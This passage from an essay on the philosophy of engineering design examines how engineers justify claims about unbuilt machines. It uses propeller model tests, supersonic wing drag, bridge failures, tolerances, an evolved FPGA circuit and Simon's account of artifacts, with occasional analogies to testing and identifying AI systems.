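Some of that 6% to 10% may have come from the flight tests themselves. Lesley worked out the power from ground tests of the engine, which lost about 3.5% of its power between the first ground test and the last. Even so, the comparison gave designers a valuable measured estimate of how wrong they would be if they applied a result from a model to an aircraft.

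So engineers can support the derivation premise without a good theory if they have data from many variants, a rule for changing scale and a check on that rule. The support is strongest inside the range they tested. A designer who wants a pitch of 0.8 diameters can estimate the result from the models at 0.7 and 0.9 if performance changes smoothly between them. The data are much less help with a pitch of 1.3. AI developers also use parameter variation when they train a series of small networks to predict how a larger one will perform, but the larger network is usually outside the range they tested.

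### Turning a pilot's opinion into a number

The propeller tests began with a definite property, since everyone agreed on what thrust was. Pilots also wanted aircraft that were stable and pleasant to handle, but a designer can't calculate pleasantness. Vincenti traces how such wishes were made specific between 1918 and 1943.

In 1937 researchers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aviation research body, drafted a set of requirements. They thought that a pilot's opinion of an aircraft depended mainly on how far and how hard the pilot had to move the controls, but they soon realised that they did not know enough about existing aircraft to say which movements and forces were acceptable. Soule published early work on the problem in *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1940). Robert Gilruth explains in *Requirements for Satisfactory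 Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1943) that researchers had to flight-test numerous aircraft to compare measurements with pilots' opinions. By the early 1940s he had tested about 16, from light aircraft to a Boeing bomber with a 150-foot wingspan.

One useful quantity was the force per g. A pilot who pulls back on the stick to tighten a turn feels heavier, and at 4 g everything in the aircraft weighs four times as much as in level flight. If holding a 4 g turn takes a pull of 18 pounds and level flight, at 1 g, takes none, the force per g is 18 ÷ 3, or 6 pounds. If the figure is too high, the pilot gets tired, and if it is too low, a careless tug could overload the wings. Engineers can calculate the force per g from drawings and measure it in flight, so they can turn a vague wish into a requirement that a designer can build to and an inspector can check.

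Force per g correlated with pilots' opinions in a varied set of aircraft, which is good evidence for the measure premise, that it is worth specifying. But pilots can like an aircraft that is dangerous in conditions they haven't met, and the correlation comes from particular aircraft, so it might not hold in others. When automatic systems later began to change how military aircraft responded to the controls, the US Air Force had to look for new ways to specify handling. Engineers have to check that measures, too, still work when they move from old machines to new ones, and companies that write standards for how an AI model should behave have the same problem.

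### A prediction that came out backwards

Soon after the Second World War, supersonic flight was so new that designers had more theory than data. In January 1946 Allen Puckett of Caltech published a way to calculate the drag on a thin wing at supersonic speed. Vincenti's group at NACA's Ames laboratory in California tested it on a family of 19 wings. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) discusses two of them.

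Both wings were triangular seen from above, and both thickened from the front edge to a ridge and then thinned towards the back. One had its ridge at 50% of the chord (the distance from front edge to rear edge), and the other at 20%. Moving the ridge forward on a triangular wing also makes it slant back more sharply. The slant affects drag because at supersonic speed a small disturbance affects only the air inside a cone that trails behind it. At Mach 1.53, or 1.53 times the speed of sound, the sides of the cone make an angle of about 41° with the direction of flight, since the sine of the angle is 1/1.53. Puckett's calculation showed the drag dropping to a low minimum once the ridge slanted back more sharply than the side of the cone. Only the ridge at 20% did so, so that wing should have had much less drag.

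In the wind tunnel, the forward-ridge wing had more drag than the other wing, although Puckett's theory had predicted less. Both wings had more drag than he had calculated, as expected, because his theory covered only the pressure of the air on the wing and left out friction. Vincenti's group suspected that friction also explained the reversed order. Friction depends on a thin layer of air next to the surface, and it is much lower where the flow in this layer is smooth than where it is turbulent. Nobody could reliably predict where on a wing the flow would change from smooth to turbulent, so the group calculated each wing's drag for entirely smooth and entirely turbulent flow. The measured drag of the forward-ridge wing was slightly above its all-turbulent figure, and that of the other wing was about midway between its two figures.

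That was suggestive, but it did not show where the flow was turbulent. Then Vincenti came across a British report in the laboratory library. W. E. Gray had coated wings with liquid and watched them dry, which happens faster where the flow is turbulent. Gray had done this only at low speeds, and the Ames group took about a month to make it work in a supersonic tunnel. They sprayed each wing black, coated it with a mixture that was mostly glycerin, ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes, dusted the wing with talcum powder and tried to blow the powder off. The powder stuck where the surface was still wet, marking the areas of smooth flow. Smooth flow covered about three quarters of the wing with its ridge at 50% but only a quarter of the other.

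The pressures that Puckett's theory predicted helped explain the difference. Engineers knew from low-speed flight that air tends to flow smoothly where the pressure falls from front to back and to become turbulent where it rises. A forward ridge reduces the pressure drag, but it also leaves a large area behind it where the pressure rises, which makes more of the flow turbulent and increases the friction.

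As with the gripper's hot motor, the derivation premise failed because a change made for one benefit also affected the result in a way the calculation left out. Puckett had said that the theory ignored friction (Vincenti describes it as a theory of air without viscosity), but knowing what a theory omits does not tell a designer which omissions will matter. Someone had to build the wings to find that out. The test still did not settle which ridge would be better on a full-sized aircraft, because the models were only six inches across and the point where flow turns turbulent depends on many things. Vincenti says the results were useful mainly for showing where more research was needed.

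### Normal and radical design

How much testing a design needs depends partly on how new it is. Design is normal when engineers work within a proven arrangement of parts, and radical when the arrangement or the operational principle behind it is new. In *What Engineers Know*, Pitt (2001) sets out Vincenti's account of normal design. Aircraft designers turn a customer's request into a technical problem, settle the overall layout, and divide the work into major components such as the wing. They then divide the work on each component by discipline, and again into narrow problems such as the shape of the wing's cross-section. Engineers can work on these problems in partial isolation, going back up the hierarchy when one decision affects another.

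The division saves a lot of work, but it is safe only if designers know which parts affect each other. Earlier examples have shown them this for familiar layouts, but they have to find it out for new ones.

de Vries, in *The Nature of Technological Knowledge*, gives an example from microchips. In 1967 Else Kooi, a chemist at Philips, found by accident that a layer of silicon nitride stops the silicon under it from oxidising. That gave Kooi a new way to grow insulating oxide exactly where a chip needed it. Then the problems began. The chemical that removed the nitride also removed the oxide. Cracks formed in the corners and showed up as white spots on the picture from a television camera tube. The oxide grew out at the edges in the shape of a bird's beak, and narrow strips of silicon that should have oxidised did not. Kooi knew the principle from the first day, but learned about each of these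 problems only by making devices and examining them.

People expect trouble from a radical design, so they look for it. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) argues that untried forms often succeed because their designers start from fundamentals and take little for granted, and that disasters come later, when the form is familiar.

### What happens when engineers stretch a proven form

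The evidence for that view comes mostly from a 1977 study by Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker. They examined 143 structural accidents and picked out a series of famous bridge failures, each involving a well-established type of bridge. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* summarises their conclusion that the engineers provided as much strength as the accepted approach required but unwittingly introduced a new kind of behaviour. A factor that hardly mattered in early bridges became decisive as the bridges got larger.

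A strut, a bar that carries a load by being squeezed, shows how this can happen. A short strut fails when its material crushes, at a load that does not depend on its length. A long one fails by buckling, or bending out sideways. It buckles at a load of π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section and L is the length, so doubling the length cuts this load to a quarter. Suppose a 5-metre strut would crush at 100 tonnes and buckle at 400. Designers who have seen only short struts check only for crushing and allow a load of 50 tonnes, which gives them a safety factor of 2. A 10-metre strut would buckle at 100 tonnes and a 14-metre strut at 51, so both still carry the allowed load. A 15-metre strut would buckle at 44 tonnes, so it collapses under a load that the designers' rule says is safe. Every strut they had built before then held, which gave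 them no warning that the rule would fail for longer ones.

Real engineers know about buckling, but the history of suspension bridges follows a similar pattern. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew that wind had wrecked earlier suspension bridges, so he stiffened the deck with trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that by the 1900s engineers had largely stopped thinking about the danger. They wanted lighter and more elegant bridges, and over time they left the stiffening out. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge of 1940 was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge in New York. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. The bridge fell in a wind of 42 miles per hour, and the investigators concluded that its design had followed accepted practice. Engineers had had warnings,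 because several other new suspension bridges had already moved in the wind.

Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian who has long written about Sibly's work, describes an earlier case in American Scientist (2004). Engineers in the 1840s made railway bridges by joining cast-iron beams end to end and reinforcing them with wrought-iron ties. The longest, over the River Dee, spanned nearly 100 feet. The government inspector disliked the approach but practically admitted to passing the bridge because so many others like it were standing. It collapsed the next year. The ties, which people thought made the bridge more secure, had added to the forces on the beams.

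A more recent example comes from two footbridges, the Solferino in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000. People push slightly from side to side as they walk, at half the rate of their footsteps. Designers had ignored this because it had never caused trouble, but these bridges were light and long enough to sway at about that rate. When the bridges began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse, and both bridges had to close. Before the Paris bridge opened, 150 people had tested it by dancing on it to a beat chosen to reveal this sort of weakness.

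Sibly and Walker noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart and suggested that engineers might forget within a generation why a rule was safe. They offered this as a point for discussion, and the pattern has not predicted much. In the 1990s Petroski thought the bridge most likely to fail around 2000 would be a cable-stayed one, whose deck hangs from straight cables fixed to towers. No cable-stayed bridge failed then, and the footbridges became the example only afterwards.

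Some of the cases also fit less well than others. The Tay Bridge in Scotland, which fell in 1879 with a train carrying 75 passengers, had no span longer than engineers had built before. The head of the inquiry called it badly designed, badly built and badly maintained, which suggests poor work more than a good method stretched too far. *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977) assessed 23 major structural accidents and found that some form of human error was the main cause. Sibly and Walker also started from failures, but measuring the risk of stretching a proven form would require counting the many stretched bridges that are still standing. Their study shows that a good record can hide a change in behaviour, but not how often that happens.

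### Borrowed knowledge and how far it reaches

In each of these cases, engineers learned about a new design from things that already existed. They used wooden models to learn about full-sized propellers, aircraft already flying to learn what pilots would accept, and shorter bridges to learn about longer ones. Knowledge of one kind of structure can also help engineers design another. The Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti* recounts his finding that lessons from building the Britannia Bridge, a Welsh railway bridge of the 1840s made from huge iron tubes, later proved useful in designing metal aircraft. *What Structural Engineers Know* (Schmidt, 2008) reports that over 70% of the knowledge people used in three California structural engineering firms came from practice.

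Choosing a machine's parts gives designers only limited knowledge of what it will do, because they learn how the parts work together from other machines. The derivation premise therefore faces a transport problem, since what designers learned from those machines may not hold for the new one.

Pitt does not think this is much of a problem. He compares engineers' reference books to cookbooks. A good table of stress calculations works anywhere, as long as its user allows for local circumstances, and it remains useful when scientific theories change. He concludes that engineering knowledge is more secure than scientific knowledge. His argument has a lot of merit. An engineer who calculates the stress in a new beam does not rely on its resemblance to one particular old beam. The theory of beams has passed tests on many materials and sizes, and engineers know a good deal about where it stops working.

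Safety margins make this kind of transport even more secure. If engineers know from experience that model tests can underestimate a force by up to 10%, they can design for 20% more than the tests show. The error only has to be smaller than the margin. A margin can also protect against something the designers have not thought of. In the strut example, the factor of 2 was meant to prevent crushing, but it also kept struts up to 14 metres long safe from buckling.

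But whether a design method carries over to a new case depends mostly on Pitt's condition that the user allows for local circumstances. The user has to know which circumstances matter, and the same knowledge is needed to place the selection nodes in a causal diagram. The designers of Tacoma Narrows had a method that had worked for decades, but their list of things to check did not include deck stiffness. A margin on cable strength could not help much, because the cables did not fail first.

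A tested range can also be too narrow in a quantity that engineers did not record, even when it is wide in the ones they did. The 9-foot propeller in the earlier example has the same shape and V/nD as the 3-foot model, so by Durand's rule it is well inside the tested range. At a V/nD of 0.6, the model's blade tips move at about 310 feet per second, while the full-sized propeller's move at about 920, over four fifths of the speed of sound. At such speeds air begins to compress around the blade and drag can rise sharply. The speed of sound does not appear in V/nD, so a designer could apply the rule correctly and still miss this problem.

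## What it means for a thing to be built to specification

Even if a propeller's designer has made no mistakes, and anything that matches the drawings will give the right thrust, someone still has to make a propeller that matches them. An inspector can check the conformity premise, that the finished thing meets the specification, by measuring the thing and comparing it with the drawings, but can check only what the drawings mention. The premise therefore looks like the easiest of the four to check, though inspection may leave things out. People also tend to describe a machine by its purpose, which it may be unable to fulfil.

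### Structure and function

Philosophers use the term technical artifact for a physical thing made to serve a function. In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) argue that such a thing has both a physical structure and a function, and that the function depends on what people intend to do with it. Physics has no concept of function, so a physical description of a screwdriver leaves out that it is for turning screws, while a purely functional description leaves out that it is made of steel. A screwdriver can also be a bad screwdriver because it has a function it can perform poorly, which a stone does not.

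Specifications mostly describe structure, but customers mostly want the function, so it matters whether anyone can deduce the function from the structure. Kroes (1998), in *Technological Explanations*, tried to do this for the Newcomen steam engine, which drained mines from about 1712. Its piston hung by a chain from one end of a large rocking beam, with pump rods at the other end. When an operator opened a valve, steam entered the cylinder and the piston rose. The operator then closed the valve and sprayed cold water into the cylinder. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, and the beam lifted the pump rods.

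Kroes could use the physics of steam, the engine's layout and the operator's actions to derive that the pump rods go up and down, but not that moving them is the engine's function. If someone had connected the same beam to a flywheel, the engine would have been for driving spinning machines, though nothing in the derivation had changed. The reverse deduction fails too. An engine for pumping must produce a certain kind of motion, but something that produces that motion isn't necessarily for pumping.

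Kroes suggests that engineers get from structure to function through rules of action, much like Bunge's. For example, if running the engine makes the rods move, people who want the rods to move should run the engine. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, objects that such rules are too easy to find. An electric guitar can smash a loudspeaker, so there is an equally good rule for people who want to smash loudspeakers, but that is not what guitars are for. In his view, Kroes has conflated how a thing can do something with why doing it counts as the thing's function.

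A design claim is about what a thing can do. Kroes's derivation supports "engines built to these drawings will raise pump rods", as long as the specification also covers when to open the valves. "Engines built to these drawings are for raising pump rods" is a claim about purpose, and it would be true even of an engine with a cracked cylinder. Similarly, a company might call its AI model a safe assistant because it made the model to be one, but that gives nobody a reason to expect the model to be safe.

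### Objections to the two natures

Mitcham (2002), in *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, welcomed the research programme but questioned its name. He thought "technical" was redundant, since people make all artifacts by some technique, and he preferred "character" to "nature". He also asked why there should be only two natures, when artifacts involve physical, chemical and structural features as well as intentions, uses and adaptations. He wondered whether the idea merely continued Descartes's division between mind and body, in which case it would face the same objections.

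Kroes and Meijers's programme offers an answer to the last point. In the philosophy of mind, people worry that one of the two descriptions may be superfluous, whereas Kroes and Meijers hold that artifacts need both. They also distinguish two ways of describing a thing, which doesn't commit them to two substances. Each description can cover many features, so Mitcham's longer list seems compatible with theirs. In *Technical Artefacts*, Kroes (2012) still defends the thesis and calls artifacts hybrid objects. Vaccari (2011) finds the programme valuable as an account of how people justify claims about artifacts, but unpersuasive as metaphysics. The metaphysical criticism matters less for design claims, because they depend on the justification.

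Vaesen (2011), in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, accepts both natures but denies that an artifact's function is all that people intend for it. In the 1920s a Dr Geyser developed the Tricho System, which removed unwanted facial hair with four-minute doses of X-rays, often once a week for several months. It also caused skin cancer. One could reply that its real function was safe hair removal, which it failed to perform. Vaesen answers that a shaver also shouldn't electrocute its user or be as loud as an aeroplane, and that a description of its function could never list every such condition. An inspector could therefore have found that a Tricho machine matched its drawings exactly, but its fault was a matter for the measure premise.

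Other features of a design are meant to help the manufacturer. In the 1980s W&T Avery redesigned a shop scale that already worked, reducing its main components from eight to four to make it easier to assemble. Vaesen uses the case to show that designers have aims besides function, but one of the benefits he lists, a lower risk of deviations from the design, also bears on conformity. If each part independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a scale contains a bad part is 7.7% with eight parts and 3.9% with four.

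### Saying what an unbuilt device is for

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed a theory of when someone is justified in saying what an artifact is for. It depends on use plans. A use plan is a series of actions for reaching a goal, at least one of which involves handling the artifact. In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) even argue that use plans rather than functions should be the basis for saying what an artifact is. This partly answers Vaesen's objection, although they published it before his paper.

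Their theory is called ICE, after the three older kinds of theory that it combines (intentional, causal-role and evolutionist). According to De Ridder's statement of it, a person is justified in ascribing a function to an artifact under three conditions:

- I: The person believes that the artifact has a certain capacity when someone uses it according to the plan, and that if the plan succeeds, this will be partly because of that capacity.
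- C: The person can justify both beliefs. An engineer might do this with theory and tests, and a customer with what it says on the box.
- E: The people who developed the plan intentionally chose the artifact for that capacity and intentionally communicated the plan to others.

De Ridder applies the conditions to his phone. He has good reason to believe that it will let him talk to his mother, and its makers designed it for such calls, so he can justifiably say that this is its function. He would be justified even if a practical joker had removed the microphone. But once he found out, he would no longer believe that the phone could transmit his voice, and condition I would fail. It would be odd to conclude that the phone is no longer for making calls, so De Ridder changes the condition to say that the artifact has the capacity or should have it.

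We can apply the same conditions to something that hasn't been built. Suppose the load limiter from the earlier gripper example, which has a scale and a gate to send heavy parts to a human worker, exists only as drawings. The designer can fully meet condition E in advance, by choosing this design because it will divert heavy parts and by sending the factory a manual. Condition I is harder to meet because it requires a belief about a particular artifact, and there isn't one yet. The designer can believe only that a limiter built to these drawings would divert heavy parts. To meet condition C, the designer has to justify that belief using theory and tests of similar gates, without any observations of the finished limiter. The factory manager can take the designer's word for it, but is then no better justified than the designer's own evidence allows.

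When a limiter arrives, the manager still needs to know whether it works, and ICE can't settle that. Under De Ridder's amended condition, a limiter with a jammed gate is still for diverting heavy parts, because it should be able to divert them. This supports a request for a refund, but the design claim was that the limiter would divert heavy parts, so someone has to check the gate.

### How a design claim can turn out false

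If the limiter fails, a faulty gate is only one possible reason. Staples (2014), in *Critical rationalism and engineering*, the sequel to a paper of the same name, classifies the possibilities. He writes the general form of an engineering theory as:

E(x, a), D(a) ⊢ R(x, a)

Here a is the artifact and x is the state of the world. D(a) means that the artifact fits its design, E(x, a) that the environment is as the theory assumes, and R(x, a) that the artifact meets its requirements. The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. Engineers often make this inference in two parts, first predicting the artifact's behaviour and then arguing that this behaviour meets the requirements.

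D(a) is the conformity premise and E(x, a) is the environment premise. The derivation premise is that the step from the left side of the formula to the right side is sound. The measure premise is outside the formula because it concerns whether the written requirements capture what people need.

Staples's best-known example of an object that departed from its design is the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where suspended walkways collapsed in 1981 and killed people. The design hung two walkways, one above the other, from the same rods. The nuts under the upper walkway would have carried only that walkway, since the rods held up the lower one. The builders used pairs of rods instead and hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper nuts. Staples attributes the change to someone wrongly judging the two arrangements to be equivalent. Builders can also understand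 a design and still execute it badly. The Kings Bridge in Melbourne, for example, failed in 1962 because of joints that had cracked immediately after welding.

The second kind of error is in the reasoning from the design to the requirement. Engineers may miscalculate, use a theory where its conditions do not hold, or leave something out of the design. Early designs for encryption machines, for example, did not restrict the electromagnetic signals the machines gave off. An eavesdropper could pick up traces of the original message from these signals without breaking the code. The machines could match their designs exactly and deliver every message correctly, but they did not keep the messages secret.

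The requirement itself may also be wrong. Drivers who found it tiring to hold a steady speed asked for something to hold the throttle still, and some early devices clamped the cable. These devices did what their designers intended, but a car with a fixed throttle slows down going uphill.

People can sometimes find such an error before building anything. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published a formal security policy for computers. Twelve years later John McLean described a hypothetical "System Z" that met all of the policy's formal conditions but let any user open any file. Specialists argued about whether this was a fair counterexample, and eventually revised what they meant by computer security.

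A single failure often doesn't reveal which premise was false. Staples points out that engineers, unlike scientists, can also correct the thing itself. A builder can replace a beam that doesn't match its drawing, but astronomers can't correct a planet that doesn't move as a theory predicts. Anyone defending a design claim could therefore excuse any failure by saying that the thing wasn't really built to the specification. To rule that out, the specification has to be definite enough for an inspector to say beforehand whether the thing meets it.

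### Tolerances and missing features

Nobody can make a shaft exactly 20 mm thick, so engineering drawings give a tolerance, the range within which a dimension may vary. Suppose a drawing specifies a 20.00 mm shaft in a 20.05 mm hole, each with a tolerance of plus or minus 0.02 mm. The tightest pair it allows is a 20.02 mm shaft in a 20.03 mm hole, with a gap of 0.01 mm. The loosest is a 19.98 mm shaft in a 20.07 mm hole, with a gap of 0.09 mm. If the shaft runs properly with any gap between those two, then every conforming shaft will work in every conforming hole, and nobody has to test each pair.

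Tolerances make conformity achievable but derivation harder, because the design has to work everywhere in the allowed range. Small deviations can add up. A stack of ten plates, each 5 mm thick plus or minus 0.1 mm, could be anywhere from 49 to 51 mm high. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the stack's typical error would be about √10 times that of one plate instead of ten times. But if one badly set machine cut all the plates, they might all be too thick, and their errors would not cancel.

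A tolerance also doesn't constrain a feature that the specification leaves out. Joseph Whitworth's 1841 standard for screws set the thread angle at 55° and fixed a pitch for each diameter. William Sellers's American version of 1864 used 60°, which was easier to make. A drawing that gave only the diameter and pitch would allow either angle, but a nut with one angle does not fit properly on a bolt with the other.

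More generally, suppose that property P depends on features s and q, and specification S sets limits for s but does not mention q. "Everything built to S has P" is then true only if P holds for every value of q that someone following S might produce. Otherwise, two objects can both conform to S when only one has P. An inspector who checks more carefully against S won't notice the difference, because S doesn't include q. Past success may not reveal it either. If every builder has bought steel from the same mill, some property of that steel may never have varied, and the first builder to use another supplier could follow the drawings exactly and get a different result.

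A specification doesn't have to mention everything about an object, and most drawings can safely omit the colour. Which features it can omit depends on the property the object is meant to have. An encryption machine's specification could ignore stray signals if its owners only wanted it to deliver messages, but not if they also wanted the messages kept secret.

### A circuit that depended on one chip

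No two chips are physically identical, but small differences usually don't affect a digital circuit's results. Designers treat any voltage in a low range as 0 and any voltage in a high range as 1, and a clock gives voltages time to settle before the circuit uses them. As long as the differences between chips stay within these voltage and timing limits, a logical description, which covers only how the 0s and 1s combine, is a good enough specification.

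Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex deliberately worked without these restrictions. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), he used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with many small cells whose functions and connections are set by a list of bits. He wanted a block of 10 by 10 cells to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, giving a high output for one and a low output for the other. This is difficult for such a small circuit because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second.

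Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, instead of designing the circuit himself. A computer generated 50 random lists of bits, loaded each one onto the real chip, played the tones and scored how well the output distinguished them. It then produced 50 new lists, mostly by combining the better ones and randomly changing a few bits. After several thousand rounds, the circuit distinguished the tones perfectly.

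To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson held individual cells at a constant value. Many cells made no difference, but others affected the output even though no path connected them to the part of the circuit that produced it. They must have done so in some way that the logical description left out, perhaps through the power supply or through electrical coupling between neighbouring cells. The circuit also worked less well when he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, and he could vouch for it only over the range of about 10°C to which it had been exposed during the search.

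If someone loaded the same bits onto another chip of the same model, an inspector could check every bit and confirm that the chip met the specification, but would have little reason to expect it to distinguish the tones. The search had scored each circuit only by what it did on one chip, so a quirk of that chip could raise the score as much as an effect that all such chips share. Adding the missing features to the specification would be hard, because nobody had a full list of them. Thompson could have scored each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, which would have favoured circuits that depend less on such quirks. Even then, the evidence that a circuit would work on the next chip would come from a sample, not from knowing why the circuit worked.

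de Jong and De Haro (2025), in *Technological Understanding*, define the understanding that designers need as the ability to design an artifact that achieves its aim by producing a phenomenon through its physical structure. Engineers who use a clock and fixed voltage ranges have this ability, and it tells them which differences between chips they can ignore. Thompson had a working circuit before he had that kind of understanding of it.

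### When two AI systems count as the same

Developers can copy a trained network's weights exactly, but when they retrain it, customers need to know whether tests of the old version still apply. The answer depends partly on what makes two systems the same. Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas proposed that two artifacts are the same in a technological sense if they share a function, an operational principle and a normal configuration. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that this account suits electric kettles better than AI systems. Engineers have no standard layout for a spam filter or a chatbot, and what counts as working correctly varies by setting.

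Ferrario replaces the last two conditions with a trustworthiness profile and a trustworthiness level. The profile lists the system's commitments, such as keeping accuracy above 90%, and the level is a number that summarises how well the system meets them. In a simple example, the level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 if it is below 70%. Two systems are the same at a given time if they have the same technical function, profile and level. A system remains the same over time if all three match at the start and the end.

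By this standard, two copies of a product can become different systems. Ferrario imagines two hospitals that buy the same tool for finding small bone fractures in X-rays. One often retrains its copy on carefully chosen data. The other retrains its copy rarely and without proper checks, and that copy becomes less reliable. Conversely, two parcel-sorting machines that run on different networks count as the same system whenever their levels are equal.

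Whether a changed system is still the same system also matters in law. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass an assessment before they go on the market, and another after any "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Its accuracy remains stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but clinicians no longer find its explanations useful. Under Ferrario's criterion, it is probably a new system because its profile has changed, unless the original commitments allowed for such changes.

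He also argues that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. In another of his examples, a vendor offers two face-recognition systems for airports and charges much more for the faster one. The authorities say they are the same system, because they are equally accurate and passengers have to queue anyway. Whether the authorities are right depends on whether speed is one of the commitments in the profile.

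This may be a reasonable way to settle contract disputes, but it is a weak basis for applying one system's test results to another. On the simple scale above, systems with accuracies of 71% and 89% have the same level. If one of the two parcel sorters fails in dim light and nobody thought to include lighting in the profile, they still count as the same, although a test of one in dim light would be no guide to the other. Before a model is trained, the developer can choose the function and write the profile, but can't measure the level.

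## The environment a design assumes

A machine that matches its drawings can still fail if people use it in conditions its designers did not expect. The environment premise rules this out. To support it, designers have to know which features of the surroundings affect the machine and what those features will be like, often before anyone has used such a machine there.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, asks in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) how anyone can make empirical statements about artifacts, which depend so much on their surroundings that they might have been quite different in other circumstances. A clock, unlike a planet's orbit, is the way it is because somebody wanted to tell the time in a certain kind of place. Simon first met the problem around 1940 while studying administration, which he compared to acting. The success of a performance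 depends on the play and on how well the actors play it, so a theory of acting might contain nothing but advice for actors. Simon wanted a theory of administration that described what organisations actually do. He answered that no organisation adapts perfectly to its goals and surroundings, and that scientists can study the limits that stop it from doing so.

### Clocks, ships and thermostats

Simon describes an artifact as an interface between two environments. The inner environment is the artifact's own material and organisation, and the outer environment is the surroundings in which it works. The artifact serves its purpose if the two suit each other. A sundial has a very simple inner environment, but it works better in Phoenix than in Boston and not at all during the Arctic winter. Eighteenth-century sailors needed a clock that kept time on a rolling ship to work out their longitude.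 The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a clock that is four minutes wrong puts the ship's calculated position off by one degree, or about 111 km at the equator. The ship's chronometer solved this problem, but it needed many delicate features that a mantelpiece clock doesn't.

Designers can often make a property hold across a wide range of surroundings. Simon calls this insulating the inner system, and his methods include passive barriers, negative feedback (measuring an error and correcting it) and adjusting to a change before it arrives. The load limiter in the gripper example is such a barrier, since it keeps heavy parts away from the gripper.

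Suppose a thermostat set to 20°C controls a heater that can keep a house up to 25 degrees warmer than the air outside. Feedback keeps the house at 20°C whether it is 15°C, 5°C or −5°C outside. The designer only needs to know that it will not get colder than −5°C, and doesn't have to predict the weather in any detail. At −15°C the heater runs all the time and the house is at 10°C.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright makes this sort of shielding central to her account of scientific laws. A nomological machine, her term discussed earlier with television sets, is an arrangement of parts that is stable enough, in stable enough surroundings, to behave regularly each time it runs. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that the laws of physics describe what happens inside such arrangements, and that there is much less regularity elsewhere. She borrows Otto Neurath's example of a banknote carried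 by the wind across a square in Vienna. Physics has no good model of where it will land. One could object that the same laws govern the banknote and the calculation is just too hard. An engineer doesn't have to settle that dispute, because on either view, putting the note in a heavy box before dropping it makes the landing predictable.

Cartwright's account clarifies how designers support the environment premise. They can show that the surroundings will be calm enough for the machine, or they can add a shield so that the machine works in more kinds of surroundings. A shield shifts part of the justification to the conformity premise, because an inspector can check whether the shield is sturdy but can't check how strong the wind will be next year. But designers can shield a machine only against influences they have thought of.

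### Predicting from the goal and predicting from the parts

Simon describes two ways to predict what an artifact will do. One is to reason from its goal and its surroundings. Someone who knows that the Arctic is snowy and that animals there hunt each other by sight can guess that many of them are white, without knowing much about their biology. Economists use the same method to predict how a firm will change its prices after a new sales tax. They assume that the firm maximises profit, and need to know very little about how its managers make decisions.

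This works because very different inner environments can do the same job. Simon's example is a device that counts to a thousand. It needs at least a thousand states and a way to move from each to the next. A wheel with a notch every third of a degree has 1,080 positions, and ten on-off switches have 1,024 combinations, so either will do. Anyone who knows that a device is a working counter can predict, without opening it, what it will show after 600 pulses.

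The weakness of this reasoning for an unbuilt machine is the word "working". A prediction from the goal assumes that the designer has succeeded, which is what a design claim is supposed to establish. Simon is aware of this. If engineers could always find an inner system that fitted the task exactly, he writes, "designing would be synonymous with wishing". "Means for scratching diamonds" states an objective, but nobody has a design until they find a material hard enough to do it. (People reason from the goal about neural networks, too, when they predict a model's behaviour from its training objective.)

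The other way is to reason from the parts. Engineers often know the mechanical, electrical or chemical laws that govern each component, and they calculate or simulate what the components will do together. They don't need to know everything about the components. The safety of a bridge depends on the strength of its steel, and a new theory of elementary particles would not change that. Simon says the difficulty is usually in predicting how the whole assembly will behave, which agrees with what Vincenti's group found when they tested a thin wing in a supersonic wind tunnel.

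The two kinds of prediction also differ in when they fail. Simon says that in a benign environment people learn from a machine only what its designers wanted it to do, while in a taxing one they learn its inner limits. A bridge in normal use is a flat surface for vehicles, and people discover the properties of its materials when they overload it. Likewise, someone who checked the heated house only on days above −5°C would learn the thermostat's setting but nothing about the size of the heater, because a heater 50% more powerful would have given the same readings. So a long record of success in mild conditions may be evidence about a design's goal, but it is very little evidence about where the design will stop working.

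### The time-sharing computers

Simon describes a case from his own field in which neither kind of prediction worked well. In the 1960s, engineers began to build time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once by switching rapidly between their jobs. The engineers understood the components and could read the designs, but Simon reports that they had only fragments of theory for predicting how a given design would behave under its users' varied demands. Most of the designs had serious deficiencies at first, and most predictions of performance were "startlingly inaccurate". Engineers made progress by building the systems, watching how they behaved and modifying them.

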